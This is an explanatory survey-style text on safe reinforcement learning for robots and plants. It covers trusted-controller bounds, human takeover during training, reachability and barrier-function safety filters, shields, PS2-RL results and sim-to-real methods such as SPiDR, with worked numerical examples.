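An older and simpler form of the idea has supporting evidence from hardware. These methods keep an explicit list of safe settings and extend it a little at a time, and according to As and colleagues, they are safe and need remarkably little data on real systems. They work only for controllers with a few adjustable numbers, such as the gains of a PID controller, because a neural network has far too many settings to search this way.

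### Starting from a trusted controller

Many plants already have a controller with a good safety record. Data centres, for example, have long run their cooling on hand-written rules that hold the temperature in range but may waste energy. Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior*, use such a controller as a reference, and let the learned policy depart from it only as far as a running cost allowance permits. At every step h of every episode, their algorithm guarantees that

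cost so far ≤ (1 + κ) × (cost so far under the trusted controller) + bh,

where κ and b are allowances that the operator chooses. Suppose that cost measures overheating, κ is 0.1 and b is 0.2 per hour. If the old rules would have accumulated a cost of 2 after one hour and 20 after ten, the new policy may reach 2.4 after one hour and 24 after ten. It cannot overheat the servers in the morning and make up for it at night, as it could under a limit on average cost.

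Only one controller can run the plant at a time, so the algorithm cannot observe what cost the trusted controller would have incurred. It bounds that cost using the most that a change in action can alter the cost and the next state, and the rate at which the effects of a disturbance fade under the trusted controller. From these it calculates how far the next action may depart from the trusted controller's action. If the learned policy proposes an action outside that limit, the algorithm substitutes the nearest allowed action. When the limit reaches zero, the algorithm uses the trusted controller's action.

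This guarantee is stronger than ActSafe's because it covers every episode from the beginning, however bad the learned policy is. It also requires more in advance, namely a trusted controller and reliable numbers for how sharply the plant can respond. Yang and colleagues argue that engineers can estimate those numbers from their knowledge of the system, which is plausible for cooling, where temperature changes gradually.

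The method suits the warehouse robot less well. A cost of 1 for touching a person and 0 otherwise jumps on contact, which violates the assumption that the cost changes gradually. A cost that rises smoothly as the robot gets closer to someone would fit better. The guarantee is also relative to the old controller, so a flaw in that controller carries over to the new one, in addition to the allowance.

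The paper uses cooling only as a motivating example. Its experiments are on scheduling computing jobs to reduce carbon emissions, and they support both the cost guarantee and an improvement in reward. The theory also shows a trade-off, because small allowances keep the learner close to the old rules and so limit how much it can improve on them.

Liu and colleagues describe earlier algorithms for finite problems that start from a known safe policy with a known cost, c₀. For one of these, the bound on reward lost during learning is proportional to 1/(d − c₀), where d is the cost limit and d − c₀ is the slack. Under a limit of 25, a trusted controller with a cost of 5 has a slack of 20. One with a cost of 24 has a slack of 1, which makes the bound 20 times as large, so a controller that only just meets the limit is a poor starting point.

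### A person who can take over

The best evidence that reinforcement learning can work directly on hardware comes from robot arms with a person watching. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained real arms on assembly and handling tasks with a system called HIL-SERL. An operator first spends about five minutes steering the arm to collect images of success and failure. A classifier trained on these images supplies the reward. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations of the task.

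During training, the operator can take control at any moment with a 3D mouse. The algorithm reuses old experience and draws half of each training batch from a store of demonstrations and the operator's corrections. Takeovers are frequent at first but become rarer as the policy improves. The table shows six of the twelve separately trained tasks, with imitation learning from a similar amount of human data for comparison.

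| Task | Training on the robot | Success, imitation learning | Success, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Fitting a solid-state drive | 1 hour | 79% | 100% |
| Picking up and plugging in a USB cable | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% |
| Fitting part of a car dashboard with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |
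| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 hours | 8% | 100% |

Training on all twelve tasks took less than 24 hours in total. Even at 20 steps per second, 2.5 hours would be only 180,000 steps, less than 1% of the 20 million in the SB-TRPO comparison. The tasks are very different, so these figures don't directly compare the algorithms. An arm over a fixed workbench also encounters much less variety than a robot driving around a warehouse.

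HIL-SERL has no cost function or cost limit. For tasks that involve contact, it relies on a low-level controller that makes the arm yield when it meets resistance and limits how far the commanded position can be from the arm's actual position. That controller has to be safe under random actions before training begins. Luo and colleagues report that training did not damage the delicate computer parts, but they report results for success and speed, not violations. Nobody made live corrections during the block-whipping task because the movement was too fast for a person to intervene usefully.

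*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) gives a better idea of how much human effort is involved. It compares its method, PACT, with an existing human-in-the-loop system on five real-robot tasks. With the existing system, a person controlled the arm for 47.1% of steps, training took 80.7 minutes, and the final success rate was 58.0%. With PACT, a person controlled the arm for 32.3% of steps, training took 63.0 minutes, and the success rate was 82.5%. A person therefore steered for roughly 38 minutes per task with the existing system and 20 with PACT, and had to watch the rest of the time. The 58.0% success rate also suggests that the perfect scores of 2024 do not automatically transfer to other robots and tasks.

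Collecting demonstrations takes additional time. *ReF-HIL* (2026) starts each of its five tasks on a real robot arm from 20 successful demonstrations. *Res-HIL* (2026) reports that collecting 100 demonstrations took 30 minutes for putting a peg in a hole and an hour for handling a cable.

Software can do part of the supervision. *UniIntervene* (2026) reports 57% fewer human interventions than HIL-SERL on five real tasks, and an 8.6% improvement in average success. Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), shares control between the learned policy and two automatic forms of correction. It keeps human override as an external safety layer, which is sensible because an automatic supervisor can miss the same dangers as the policy.

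These studies measure how often people intervene, but that rate can fall without the system becoming safer. The operator may stop paying attention, or the arm may get stuck less often while coming just as close to breaking things. Logging the reason for each takeover would separate those that prevent damage from those that help a stuck arm. It would also give a cost critic examples of near misses without waiting for an accident.

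Human intervention can also make a robot's behaviour worse. *ROVE* (2026) treats human corrections on humanoid robots as mixed in quality, because controlling so many joints remotely is difficult. It cites work on robot hands in which a mismatch when the operator took over caused abrupt jumps and worse behaviour afterwards.

A human supervisor also needs time to react. During a half-second reaction, a policy that makes 20 decisions per second makes ten more, and a robot driving at 1.5 metres per second travels 75 centimetres. The warehouse robot would need a low speed limit and an automatic stop as well as a supervisor.

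### Adapting without further training

A robot that moves to a new warehouse does not have to learn everything again. In-context reinforcement learning trains a policy across many related tasks, then freezes the network's weights. The policy's input includes a record of its earlier episodes in the new warehouse, and its behaviour changes as the record grows. A robot that bumped into a shelf in the first episode can avoid it in the second without retraining.

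*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* adds a check on each action to such a policy. The check compares the action's predicted future cost with the cost budget left in the episode, and makes actions that would exceed the budget less likely. If 5 units remain and an action has a predicted cost of 7, it would exceed the budget by 2, so its weight shrinks to e⁻², or about 14%. The robot may still choose it, so the method does not guarantee that an episode stays within budget.

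Most of the experience is collected in pretraining, before the policy is deployed at a new site. On the navigation tasks, pretraining took 4.5 million steps in each training environment (3,000 rounds of 1,500 steps). Collecting that many steps on one real robot would take 2.6 days per environment, so pretraining is better done in a simulator. The training environments also have to resemble the new site closely enough for the policy to identify what kind of place it is in.

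In simulated tests on 100 new tasks per benchmark, the check usually helped quickly. In a small grid world with hidden obstacles, average cost fell from 1.66 to 0.87, and average return rose from 0.62 to 0.9. On two navigation tasks, the shielded robot at first incurred more cost than the unshielded one. With the Point robot, its cost became lower in the third episode and averaged 25% less over the remaining episodes. With Car, its cost became lower in the second episode and averaged 20% less over the rest. On HalfCheetah, a running task, cost fell by 81%, but return fell by 39%. Most budget violations occurred when the budget was close to zero, where even a small prediction error can cause one.

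*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) pretrains the in-context policy without trial and error, by training a sequence model to imitate the records of a hand-designed teacher. The teacher explores an unfamiliar task more widely when it has more budget left and avoids places where it has already incurred a cost. Once it finds the goal, it switches to an expert policy. Somebody has to design the search, the expert and the moment of switching for each kind of task, and the teacher still needs an environment in which to collect its records.

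Their other addition, A-Lag, moves the Lagrange multiplier, λ, from training to deployment. A small part of the network predicts the immediate cost of each action, and λ sets how heavily that prediction counts against it. The usual rule updates λ after each episode. With their settings, exceeding the budget by 20 when the largest possible budget is 50 raises λ by 40% of its maximum value.

On five simulated benchmarks, models with A-Lag had a lower average cost than the same kind of model without it, but a lower final return on four. With A-Lag, the share of episodes over the cost budget fell from 20.7% to about 16.4% on Car navigation and hardly changed on Point navigation (13.9% and 13.7%). On HalfCheetah, it rose from 12.3% to 15.8%, even though average cost fell.

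The largest improvement was on the running task with the four-legged Ant, where the share of episodes over budget fell from 35.6% to 18.4%. With λ fixed at zero, the A-Lag model was already over budget in only 21.0% of episodes, so the multiplier accounted for just 2.6 percentage points of the drop. Chance differences between training runs may account for much of the rest, because both models learn to choose actions in the same way. The multiplier also increased the average amount over budget across all episodes from 1.56 to 2.23. Violations became rarer but larger, which is worse if severe accidents matter most.

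A-Lag predicts only the next step's cost, so it gives little warning of harm that develops over several steps, such as a robot going too fast to stop before a junction. It also begins each deployment with λ at zero and can correct only after an episode ends. In all five benchmarks, violations dropped after the first episode. A robot's first run in a new warehouse would therefore have the least protection, and the operator would have to set a low speed limit or keep people out of the aisles during that run.

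## The computing cost of guarantees

A safety filter replaces unsafe actions before the robot carries them out, so it can protect the robot from the first run onward, even before the policy has learned much. Guaranteeing safety requires working out which states the robot can still recover from. The computation this takes can grow very quickly with the number of variables that describe the robot.

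### Invariant sets

A collision can become unavoidable before a robot touches anything. Suppose the warehouse robot can brake at 2 metres per second squared, so that at speed v it needs v²/4 metres to stop. At 2 metres per second, it needs 1 metre. If it is heading for a shelf 0.8 metres away at that speed, it has not yet broken any rule, but it will hit the shelf whatever it does.

An invariant set is a set of safe states in which some controller can keep the system indefinitely, so it leaves such states out. For a robot at distance x from the shelf and moving toward it at speed v, the set contains every state with x − v²/4 ≥ 0. The filter lets an action through if the next state is still in the set, and brakes otherwise. If the robot starts inside the set and can brake as hard as the formula requires, it never hits the shelf, however bad the policy is.

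A system usually has many invariant sets. A robot that stands still forever is in one, but it doesn't do its task. Designers want the largest set they can find, because the safety filter then interferes least with the task.

### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Most machines have no simple formula like the one for braking, but Hamilton–Jacobi reachability finds the largest invariant set numerically. It uses the same kind of value function, V, as the filter for spilled sweets, but with a measured safety margin in place of the classifier's score. The invariant set consists of the states where V is at least zero. With the distance to the shelf as the margin, the robot at 0.8 metres is outside the set, with V = −0.2, because even full braking would take it 20 centimetres too far.

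The classical method lays a grid over all possible states and first sets V at each point to that point's present margin. It then repeatedly recalculates V at every point with the spill filter's formula until the values stop changing. Each pass accounts for dangers one time step further ahead. The full version also assumes that disturbances, such as gusts of wind, always push in the worst direction, so its result holds for any disturbance up to a chosen size.

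The grid makes this method computationally demanding. According to Molu, Renganathan and Cho (2026) in *HJ-Gauss*, the method's memory use is proportional to Mⁿ for n state variables with M grid points each. The table shows the memory needed for M = 100, with four bytes per point.

| State variables | Grid points | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 40 kilobytes |
| 3 | 1 million | 4 megabytes |
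| 5 | 10 billion | 40 gigabytes |
| 6 | 1 trillion | 4 terabytes |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 400 million terabytes |

More powerful computers help little, since a hundred times more memory adds only one variable. *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems* (Chen and Tomlin, 2015) puts the practical limit at about five variables. A coarser grid would save memory, but ten points per variable would resolve the altitude of a drone under a 3-metre ceiling only to about 30 centimetres.

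Chen and Tomlin found an exact shortcut for systems that split into parts with no influence on each other. For a system of two parts with three variables each, the shortcut reduces the total from a trillion points to 2 million. A humanoid robot does not split this way, because moving an arm shifts the balance of the whole body.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function, h, describes an invariant set by a formula that is positive inside the set and zero at its edge. The filter requires that

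rate of change of h ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. The machine may therefore approach the edge quickly from far away, but must slow down as it gets closer. Take h = x − v²/4 and α = 1 per second for the robot near the shelf. At 2 metres from the shelf and 2 metres per second, h is 1, so it may fall by at most 1 per second. At constant speed it would fall by 2 per second, and braking at b metres per second squared reduces this to 2 − b. The robot therefore has to brake at 1 or more. If the policy proposes to keep going at the same speed, the filter picks the nearest allowed action, which is to brake at exactly 1.

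Finding the nearest allowed action takes very little computing, but finding a valid h is much harder because h has to respect the limits of the brakes and motors. One approach, sum-of-squares optimisation, searches for a polynomial h that is provably valid. According to *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026), this approach scales poorly with the number of state variables and often gives a much smaller safe set than Hamilton–Jacobi reachability.

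Yun and colleagues considered both methods impractical for a drone with ten state variables. They instead tested a high-order barrier function, which avoids the search by differentiating the safety condition until a control input appears in it. When the condition is to stay below a ceiling, thrust appears before the tilt commands, so the resulting filter can reduce thrust but cannot turn the drone away from the ceiling.

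### Shields for finite models

A shield filters a robot's actions using a model with finitely many states, such as a warehouse floor divided into cells. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents software that calculates shields. For each action in each state, the software finds the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the robot behaves as safely as possible afterward. The shield allows actions whose risk is no higher than a threshold, δ. A "pre-shield" removes the other actions before the policy chooses, while a "post-shield" replaces an unsafe choice with a fallback such as braking. If every action is too risky, the pre-shield allows the least risky one. The software calculates all the risks once, before training.

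The threshold δ applies to each action separately, so a positive δ does not limit the risk of a whole episode to δ. In the sample code, δ is 5% and the calculation covers the next 15 steps. If a robot took a new 5% risk of an immediate accident at each of those steps, its chance of an accident would be 54%.

Writing the model is a large part of the work. It requires a specialised modelling language and the skill to leave out irrelevant detail without losing the guarantee. Pranger and Könighofer automated this step for a family of small grid worlds, but a real site would still need its own model. Each moving object also multiplies the number of states. On a floor with 1,000 cells, a robot and one worker have a million possible combinations of positions, and a robot and three workers have a trillion. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025)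 speeds up the calculation by splitting the model into connected parts and processing them in parallel.

### Learned reachability values

A neural network that estimates V from a state can replace the grid. Memory use then depends on the size of the network instead of the number of possible states. However, training fits V only at sampled states, so the network can be wrong between them, and the proof no longer holds.

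*Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) shows how much the error can vary. It tested several methods on a simulated drone with ten state variables flying among spheres. With DeepReach, an earlier learned method, the drone collided in 0.10% to 13.2% of flights, depending on the setting. The paper's own method reduced the collision rate to between 0.004% and 0.16%, but among dense obstacles it classified only 79% of the reference safe set as safe. Exact values were infeasible to compute for comparison, for the reason given in the table above.

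The dangerous errors are those that label an unsafe state safe. To guard against them, *Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes two estimates of V for each training state and uses the lower one. Lee, Lee and colleagues tested the method on systems with up to 40 state variables. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) also reports experiments with learned values on real robots. These methods can handle more variables than a grid can, but their safety still has to be established by testing.

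*Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) presents a method, SSM, that learns a reachability value during ordinary reinforcement learning. Its safety critic predicts the worst future violation instead of the total cost. In states the critic classifies as recoverable, the policy learns to pursue reward with actions the critic rates as safe. In other states, it learns to reduce the worst violation. The policy is a diffusion model, which produces an action by removing noise from a random starting point in five steps. It can represent two separate options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right, where a simpler policy might average them and drive into the obstacle.

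On a simulated drone with nine state variables, SSM trained in about one hour, while the fastest of the other methods took about 2.5 hours. SSM needed 1 million steps, while two other reachability methods needed 4 million and 6 million. Some of the other methods may have run on a slower graphics card, so the step counts are a fairer comparison than the training times. The largest task was a simulated F-16 aircraft with 16 state variables.

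With its default settings, SSM violated the constraint in 2.2% of 500 drone episodes. The critic evaluates each state by comparing several candidate actions. Increasing their number from 8 to 32 eliminated the violations, while the drone's final error rose from 0.32 to 0.45. Zero violations in 500 episodes is still consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 0.6%.

Li and colleagues prove that a known limit on the critic's error would solve this problem, because the policy could keep that much extra margin, but they note that it is hard to know when such a limit holds. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) face the same difficulty in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*. They combine safety and reward in a single value function and prove convergence for finite problems, but their neural networks achieved near-zero rather than zero violations.

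### How PS2-RL works

Yun and colleagues avoid calculating an invariant set in advance. They show that a state is recoverable by finding a single controller that brings the machine safely from there to a known refuge, which a simulation can check in a fraction of a millisecond. Their method, PS2-RL ("Provably Safe, yet Scalable"), builds on an older technique, the backup control barrier function.

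The designer begins with a small base set that is provably invariant. For the drone, the set contains states close to hovering at 2 metres. A standard linear controller keeps the drone in this set and below 2.49 metres, well under the 3-metre ceiling. The proof is manageable because it covers only a small region around one equilibrium.

Reinforcement learning then trains a backup policy to reach the base set from further away. The policy's score is βᴺ if it arrives safely after N steps, and 0 if it breaks a constraint first or never arrives. At β = 0.99, the value used for the drone, arriving after 50 steps scores 0.61 and after 100 steps scores 0.37. The policy therefore learns to arrive safely and as soon as possible.

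The backup policy does not need its own safety proof. Before each decision, the software simulates the backup policy from the current state for two seconds, in 100 steps. The state counts as recoverable if the simulated drone stays under the ceiling and finishes in the base set. A poor backup policy shrinks the set of recoverable states, but it does not cause the software to accept an unsafe state.

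The software also calculates how a small change in the current action would affect each point of this simulated retreat. This gives linear inequalities that the action must satisfy to keep a safe retreat possible. The drone has 110 inequalities: 101 for the points along the retreat, one for arrival in the base set, and eight for the upper and lower limits of its four controls.

Finally, a projection layer at the end of the policy network replaces the proposed action with the closest one that satisfies every inequality. From a recoverable state, at least one such action always exists, because the backup policy's action satisfies them all. The task policy trains with the layer in place, so it learns which proposals work well after correction. It can't learn this if a filter is added after training, and Rao and colleagues note that such a filter can make jerky corrections near the boundary when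 the task policy keeps trying to cross it.

### Results on a vehicle and a drone

Yun and colleagues tested PS2-RL on two simulated tasks in which following the assigned path exactly would be unsafe. In one, a vehicle with three state variables is assigned a wave-shaped path that swings 2.5 metres to each side, in a lane that allows only 1.8 metres. In the other, a drone with ten state variables is assigned a vertical loop that peaks at 3.5 metres, under a 3-metre ceiling. They trained each method with ten random seeds and tested each policy on 1,000 episodes.

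The table shows the typical distance from the path (root-mean-square error) and the share of episodes without a violation. It gives sideways error for the vehicle and position error for the drone.

| Method | Vehicle error | Vehicle safety | Drone error | Drone safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1 per unsafe step | 0.53 m | 1.8% | 1.00 m | 47.3% |
| Penalty of 1,000 per unsafe step | 1.11 m | 100% | 1.14 m | 99.9% |
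| SAC with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.52 m | 30.0% | 1.94 m | 58.6% |
| CPO | 2.51 m | 64.2% | 10.62 m | 70.0% |
| Control barrier function | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m | 100% |
| Switching to a recovery policy | 0.68 m | 97.8% | 1.99 m | 100% |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m | 100% |
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m | 100% |

PS2-RL with a learned backup policy followed the path most closely of all the methods that were always safe. The learned backup helped because it could rescue the drone from 84% of the states relevant to the task, compared with 60% for the hand-designed one. Near the ceiling, the figures were 69.3% and 35.5%. The vehicle problem has only three variables, so its largest invariant set can be calculated on a grid. In a separate test with a longer, three-second retreat, the learned backup recovered 98% of that set at one speed.

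The plain penalty of 1,000 kept the vehicle safe in all 10,000 episodes, and the drone's worst violation was 4 millimetres above the ceiling. This method needs no filter while the machine runs, and no equations of motion beyond the simulator used for training. An operator who could accept about twice the tracking error would get almost the same safety record in testing.

That record is weaker than a proof, since 10,000 episodes without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.03%. The designer also cannot tell from the method beforehand that a penalty of 1,000 will work and a penalty of 1 will not. But the experiment tested only these two penalties, and a value between them might have followed the path more closely while staying safe.

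The two constrained methods, SAC with a Lagrange multiplier and CPO, violated the limits in 30% to 70% of episodes. On each task, both methods produced at least one policy that violated the limits in every episode. Both used a cost limit of zero, which puts Lagrangian methods at a disadvantage. They also used PS2-RL's training settings wherever those applied, so separate tuning might have improved them.

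### Time and hardware

All the training ran on a single V100, a graphics processor released in 2017. The backup policy took 14 minutes to train for the vehicle and 40 minutes for the drone. The task policy took 4.35 hours for the vehicle and 12.75 hours for the drone. The safety guarantee does not depend on training the task policy, because the projection layer makes any task policy safe, even an untrained one.

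Each decision took 0.34 milliseconds for the vehicle and 0.62 for the drone, which has 20 milliseconds between decisions. Critics can make training much slower, as they did for SB-TRPO, but they do not have to run once the policy is in use. The projection layer still has to run then, so its speed continues to matter after training.

Yun and colleagues then added a wall on each side of the drone, which raised the number of inequalities from 110 to 312. Training time grew by 12.8%, to 14.38 hours, and decision time by 31.9%, to 0.82 milliseconds. The drone stayed safe in every episode, with a position error of 0.74 metres. Extra constraints therefore add fairly little computing time, at least when they are as simple as a wall.

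### Removing the projection layer

The trained network is not safe without the layer that corrects its actions. When Yun and colleagues switched off the layer in their best drone policy, the drone rose above the ceiling in all 1,000 test episodes, by an average of 49 centimetres. The layer had corrected all the unsafe actions the network proposed during training, so the network had not learned to avoid them.

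The opposite test added the layer to a policy trained without any safety constraint. This combination was safe in every episode, but training with the layer lowered tracking errors by 41% to 45%.

If a software fault or an engineer bypasses the PS2-RL layer, the remaining policy is dangerous. A machine that runs PS2-RL therefore needs an independent way to stop if the layer fails or responds too slowly. A policy trained with a high penalty doesn't depend on such a layer because it has itself learned to avoid the ceiling.

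### What the guarantee assumes

The proof requires exact knowledge of how the machine responds to each action, with no randomness. The experiments met this condition because the layer and the simulated drone used the same equations. The 100% safety record confirms that the software works as proved, but it is little evidence about a real drone with worn motors in gusty wind. Yun and colleagues leave uncertain dynamics and hardware tests to future work. They also suggest using a differentiable simulator where engineers have no equations, but the inequalities would then be approximate and need an extra margin.

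The machine must also start in a recoverable state. The experiments ensured this by rejecting any starting state from which the simulated backup policy failed to reach the base set in time. The learned backup could not recover the drone from 16% of the states relevant to the task, or from 31% of those near the ceiling. If a gust pushed the drone into one of these states, the guarantee would no longer hold, and there might be no action that satisfied all the inequalities.

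The constraints must be written as formulas in the state variables, such as altitude below 3 metres. A filter that learns to recognise danger from camera images can handle hazards such as spilled sweets, but its classifier can be wrong, so a proof that relies on it would be only as reliable as the classifier's labels.

### From ten variables to a humanoid or a plant

Ten variables are few for a working machine. A humanoid robot with 30 joints has 72, counting an angle and a speed for each joint and 12 numbers for the position, orientation and motion of its trunk. A model of an industrial plant might track 300 temperatures, pressures and flows. At 100 points per variable, a grid would need 10¹⁴⁴ points for the humanoid and 10⁶⁰⁰ for the plant.

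PS2-RL's computation grows much more slowly. According to Yun and colleagues, the part that depends on the number of state variables, n, grows with n³. Going from 10 variables to 72 multiplies it by about 370, and going from 10 to 300 multiplies it by 27,000. If the drone's whole decision time of 0.62 milliseconds grew this way, a decision would take about 0.23 seconds for the humanoid and 17 seconds for the plant. These figures are rough because only part of the 0.62 milliseconds depends on n, and extra motors or valves add more computation.

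By this estimate, the humanoid would be too slow to keep its balance, while a plant that makes one decision every few minutes would have time to spare. But the plant's safe shutdown may take longer to simulate. A five-hour shutdown simulated in one-minute steps would need 300 steps instead of 100, which would raise the decision time to about 50 seconds.

The method also relies on motion that changes smoothly, but when the humanoid's feet touch the floor, the forces on them change abruptly. The humanoid's base set is harder to find too, since even standing still takes constant corrections.

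The warehouse robot is a much easier case. Its state has only five variables (two for position, plus heading, speed and turning rate), and standing still is a ready-made base set. The people around it are harder to model. The model must either predict where they will walk or assume that they might step in front of the robot at any moment. Under the second assumption, the filter would keep the robot almost stationary whenever someone was near.

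## Carrying safety from simulation to hardware

Accidents in a simulator hurt no one, and an hour of computing can replace months of driving. But the safety limit applies only to the simulated machine. Because the simulator doesn't match reality exactly (the sim-to-real gap), a policy that stays within the limit in simulation can exceed it as soon as it controls the real machine.

### How a safe policy becomes unsafe

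Suppose the warehouse robot, which needs 1 metre to stop from 2 metres per second, learned in simulation to start braking 1.1 metres from a shelf. On the real floor, worn tyres might reduce its braking from 2 to 1.6 metres per second squared, which would lengthen the stop to 1.25 metres. A delay of a tenth of a second between the decision and the brakes would add 20 centimetres. A scanner that overestimates distance by 15 centimetres would make the robot start braking only 95 centimetres from the shelf. Any one of these errors would cause a collision, even though the robot stopped in time in the simulator.

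Training tends to produce narrow margins like this one. Faster driving usually earns more reward, so the policy's cost ends up close to the limit d, where a small error in the simulator can put it over the limit on hardware.

Some policies cannot move to a real machine without changes. According to *Sim2Real-AD* (2026), most driving policies trained in simulators depend on inputs specific to the simulator and give commands that assume its physics, so they fail when put directly into a car, even if they drove well in simulation.

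### Domain randomisation

The usual remedy for wrong physics is domain randomisation, which trains the policy across many variants of the simulator. Each variant has its own physical parameters, ξ, such as friction, mass and motor strength, drawn at random from a range that the designer chooses. The algorithm runs the policy in many variants in parallel and looks for the policy that will

maximise the average of J_R over ξ, subject to the average of J_C over ξ ≤ d.

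A robot trained with both good and poor grip learns to leave more room for braking. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained driving policies in a simple traffic simulator and tested them in CARLA, a more detailed one. To vary how the cars responded during training, they multiplied each car's steering and acceleration commands by hidden factors between 0.9 and 1.1. Policies trained without this variation steered too much or too little in CARLA and made no meaningful progress.

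The limit applies to the average cost over variants, so a policy can meet it even if its cost in one variant is far higher. For example, a policy with costs of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 70 in five variants has an average cost of 24, which meets a limit of 25. If the real floor resembles the fifth variant, the real cost will be about 70.

*SPiDR* (As, Qu et al., 2025) proves with a small example that domain randomisation can fail even when every simulated variant is close to reality. In a warehouse version of the example, a robot chooses between two routes, each of which can lead to either a busy aisle, where every step has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or an empty aisle, where both are 0. In every simulator, the first route leads to the busy aisle 60% of the time and the second 50% of the time. The cost limit allows the robot to end up in the busy aisle at most 60% of the time, so training picks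 the first route. On the real floor, the chances are 70% and 60%, so only the second route meets the limit. The proof holds however small the error is, because every simulator underestimates the chance of reaching the busy aisle and the trained policy leaves no margin below the cost limit.

### Planning for the worst model

A robust CMDP replaces the average with the worst case. The designer specifies a set of possible models of the machine. Among the policies whose cost stays at or below d in every model, the algorithm looks for the one with the highest worst-case reward. In the five-variant example, the policy would have to bring the cost of 70 down to 25. If one of the models matches the real machine, the policy also meets the limit on that machine.

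Finding such a policy is much harder than averaging. The algorithm has to search for the best policy and also for the worst model, and it must repeat the search for the worst model whenever the policy changes. As and colleagues note that the worst model for cost may differ from the worst for reward. For example, a slippery floor might cause the most collisions, while a weak motor causes the slowest deliveries.

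*Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes further obstacles. Under mild conditions, a Lagrange multiplier can find the best policy for an ordinary CMDP because the problem has a convex structure, which a robust CMDP lacks. Newer methods avoid the multiplier, but they need a computationally intensive repeated search that noise in the cost estimates can disrupt.

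The shape of the set also affects how realistic the worst case is and how hard it is to compute. With a "rectangular" set, the algorithm can pick the worst model separately for each state and action, which keeps the calculation manageable. But the resulting worst case may combine a slippery floor when the robot brakes with a grippy one when it accelerates, although a real floor has only one level of friction. For sets that rule out such combinations, even finding the worst case for a single policy is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently for large problems.

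Mukhopadhyay and colleagues use a set of models for which the worst case has a simple formula. Their algorithm adds a term proportional to the size of the critic's weights to each training error, so it doesn't need to search through the models. They also limit the highest cost in an episode instead of the total. In simulation, the method stayed within this limit when the dynamics changed. The formula assumes that the critic is linear in its features. The set is also defined by a mathematical distance between models, which an engineer may find hard to relate to worn tyres or a heavier load.

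### How SPiDR works

SPiDR (short for "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization") keeps ordinary domain randomisation and changes only the cost. It starts from a bound on the cost that a policy will have on the real machine:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + γL/(1 − γ) × average mismatch.

The mismatch is the distance between the simulator's predicted next state and the real machine's next state, averaged over the situations the policy encounters in simulation. L is the largest change in expected future cost that a one-unit change in the state can cause. At γ = 0.99, γ/(1 − γ) is 99. If moving the robot by a metre changes its expected future cost by at most 10, an average mismatch of 1 centimetre per step adds 99 × 10 × 0.01 = 9.9 to the bound. A policy with a simulated cost of 20 could then have a real cost of up to 29.9 and exceed a limit of 25.

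Both terms are averages over the same simulated steps, so the algorithm can add a penalty for the mismatch to the cost of each step. Measuring the mismatch would require data from the real machine, so As and colleagues estimate it from disagreement among simulators. At each step, n simulator variants start from the same state, apply the same action and predict the next state. The penalty, v, is the variance of these predictions, summed over all state variables.

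Suppose four variants predict that the warehouse robot's speed after hard braking will be 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6 metres per second. The variance is 0.05. For steady driving, they predict 1.98, 1.99, 2.01 and 2.02, and the variance is 0.00025. SPiDR replaces the cost c with

c + λv,

where λ is a fixed weight that the user chooses. (It is separate from the Lagrange multiplier, which has the same symbol.) With λ = 20, hard braking has an extra cost of 1, as much as a collision if a collision costs 1, and steady driving has an extra cost of 0.005. The policy therefore learns to slow down early and gently, where the simulators agree about the outcome.

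Any CMDP algorithm can then train the policy with the altered cost and the original limit. As and colleagues used SAC and PPO with several ways of enforcing the limit, including a Lagrange multiplier and Sauté RL.

### Results on a race car and a walking robot

The SPiDR experiments ran policies trained only in simulation on two real machines. One was a fast remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or leaving an arena. The cost of hitting an obstacle was the car's kinetic energy, so faster collisions counted for more. The other was the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot that had to follow commands to walk and turn. It received a cost of 1 whenever a joint entered the outer quarter of its range, because extreme positions can make the legs collide and cause a fall or damage. Each car policy had five trials, and each Go1 policy had ten.

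SPiDR met the cost limit on both machines. Plain domain randomisation met it in simulation but greatly exceeded it on the hardware. Caution also helped the car with its task, because the policy trained with plain domain randomisation drove too fast and often overshot the goal. The two methods lost about the same amount of reward on the Go1 in moving from simulation to the real robot. The safety result was the same when As and colleagues replaced SAC with PPO.

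As and colleagues also compared SPiDR with RAMU, a robust method from 2024 that trains in a single simulator and makes its value estimates pessimistic. On the Go1, RAMU followed the commands in about 12% of trials (±4.8 percentage points) and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial without falling. This is weak evidence against robust methods in general, because RAMU ran with its default settings and without domain randomisation, which they consider the main reason for the falls. They suggest that combining the two might work better. In simulated tests on four standard control tasks, RAMU and SPiDR did about equally well.

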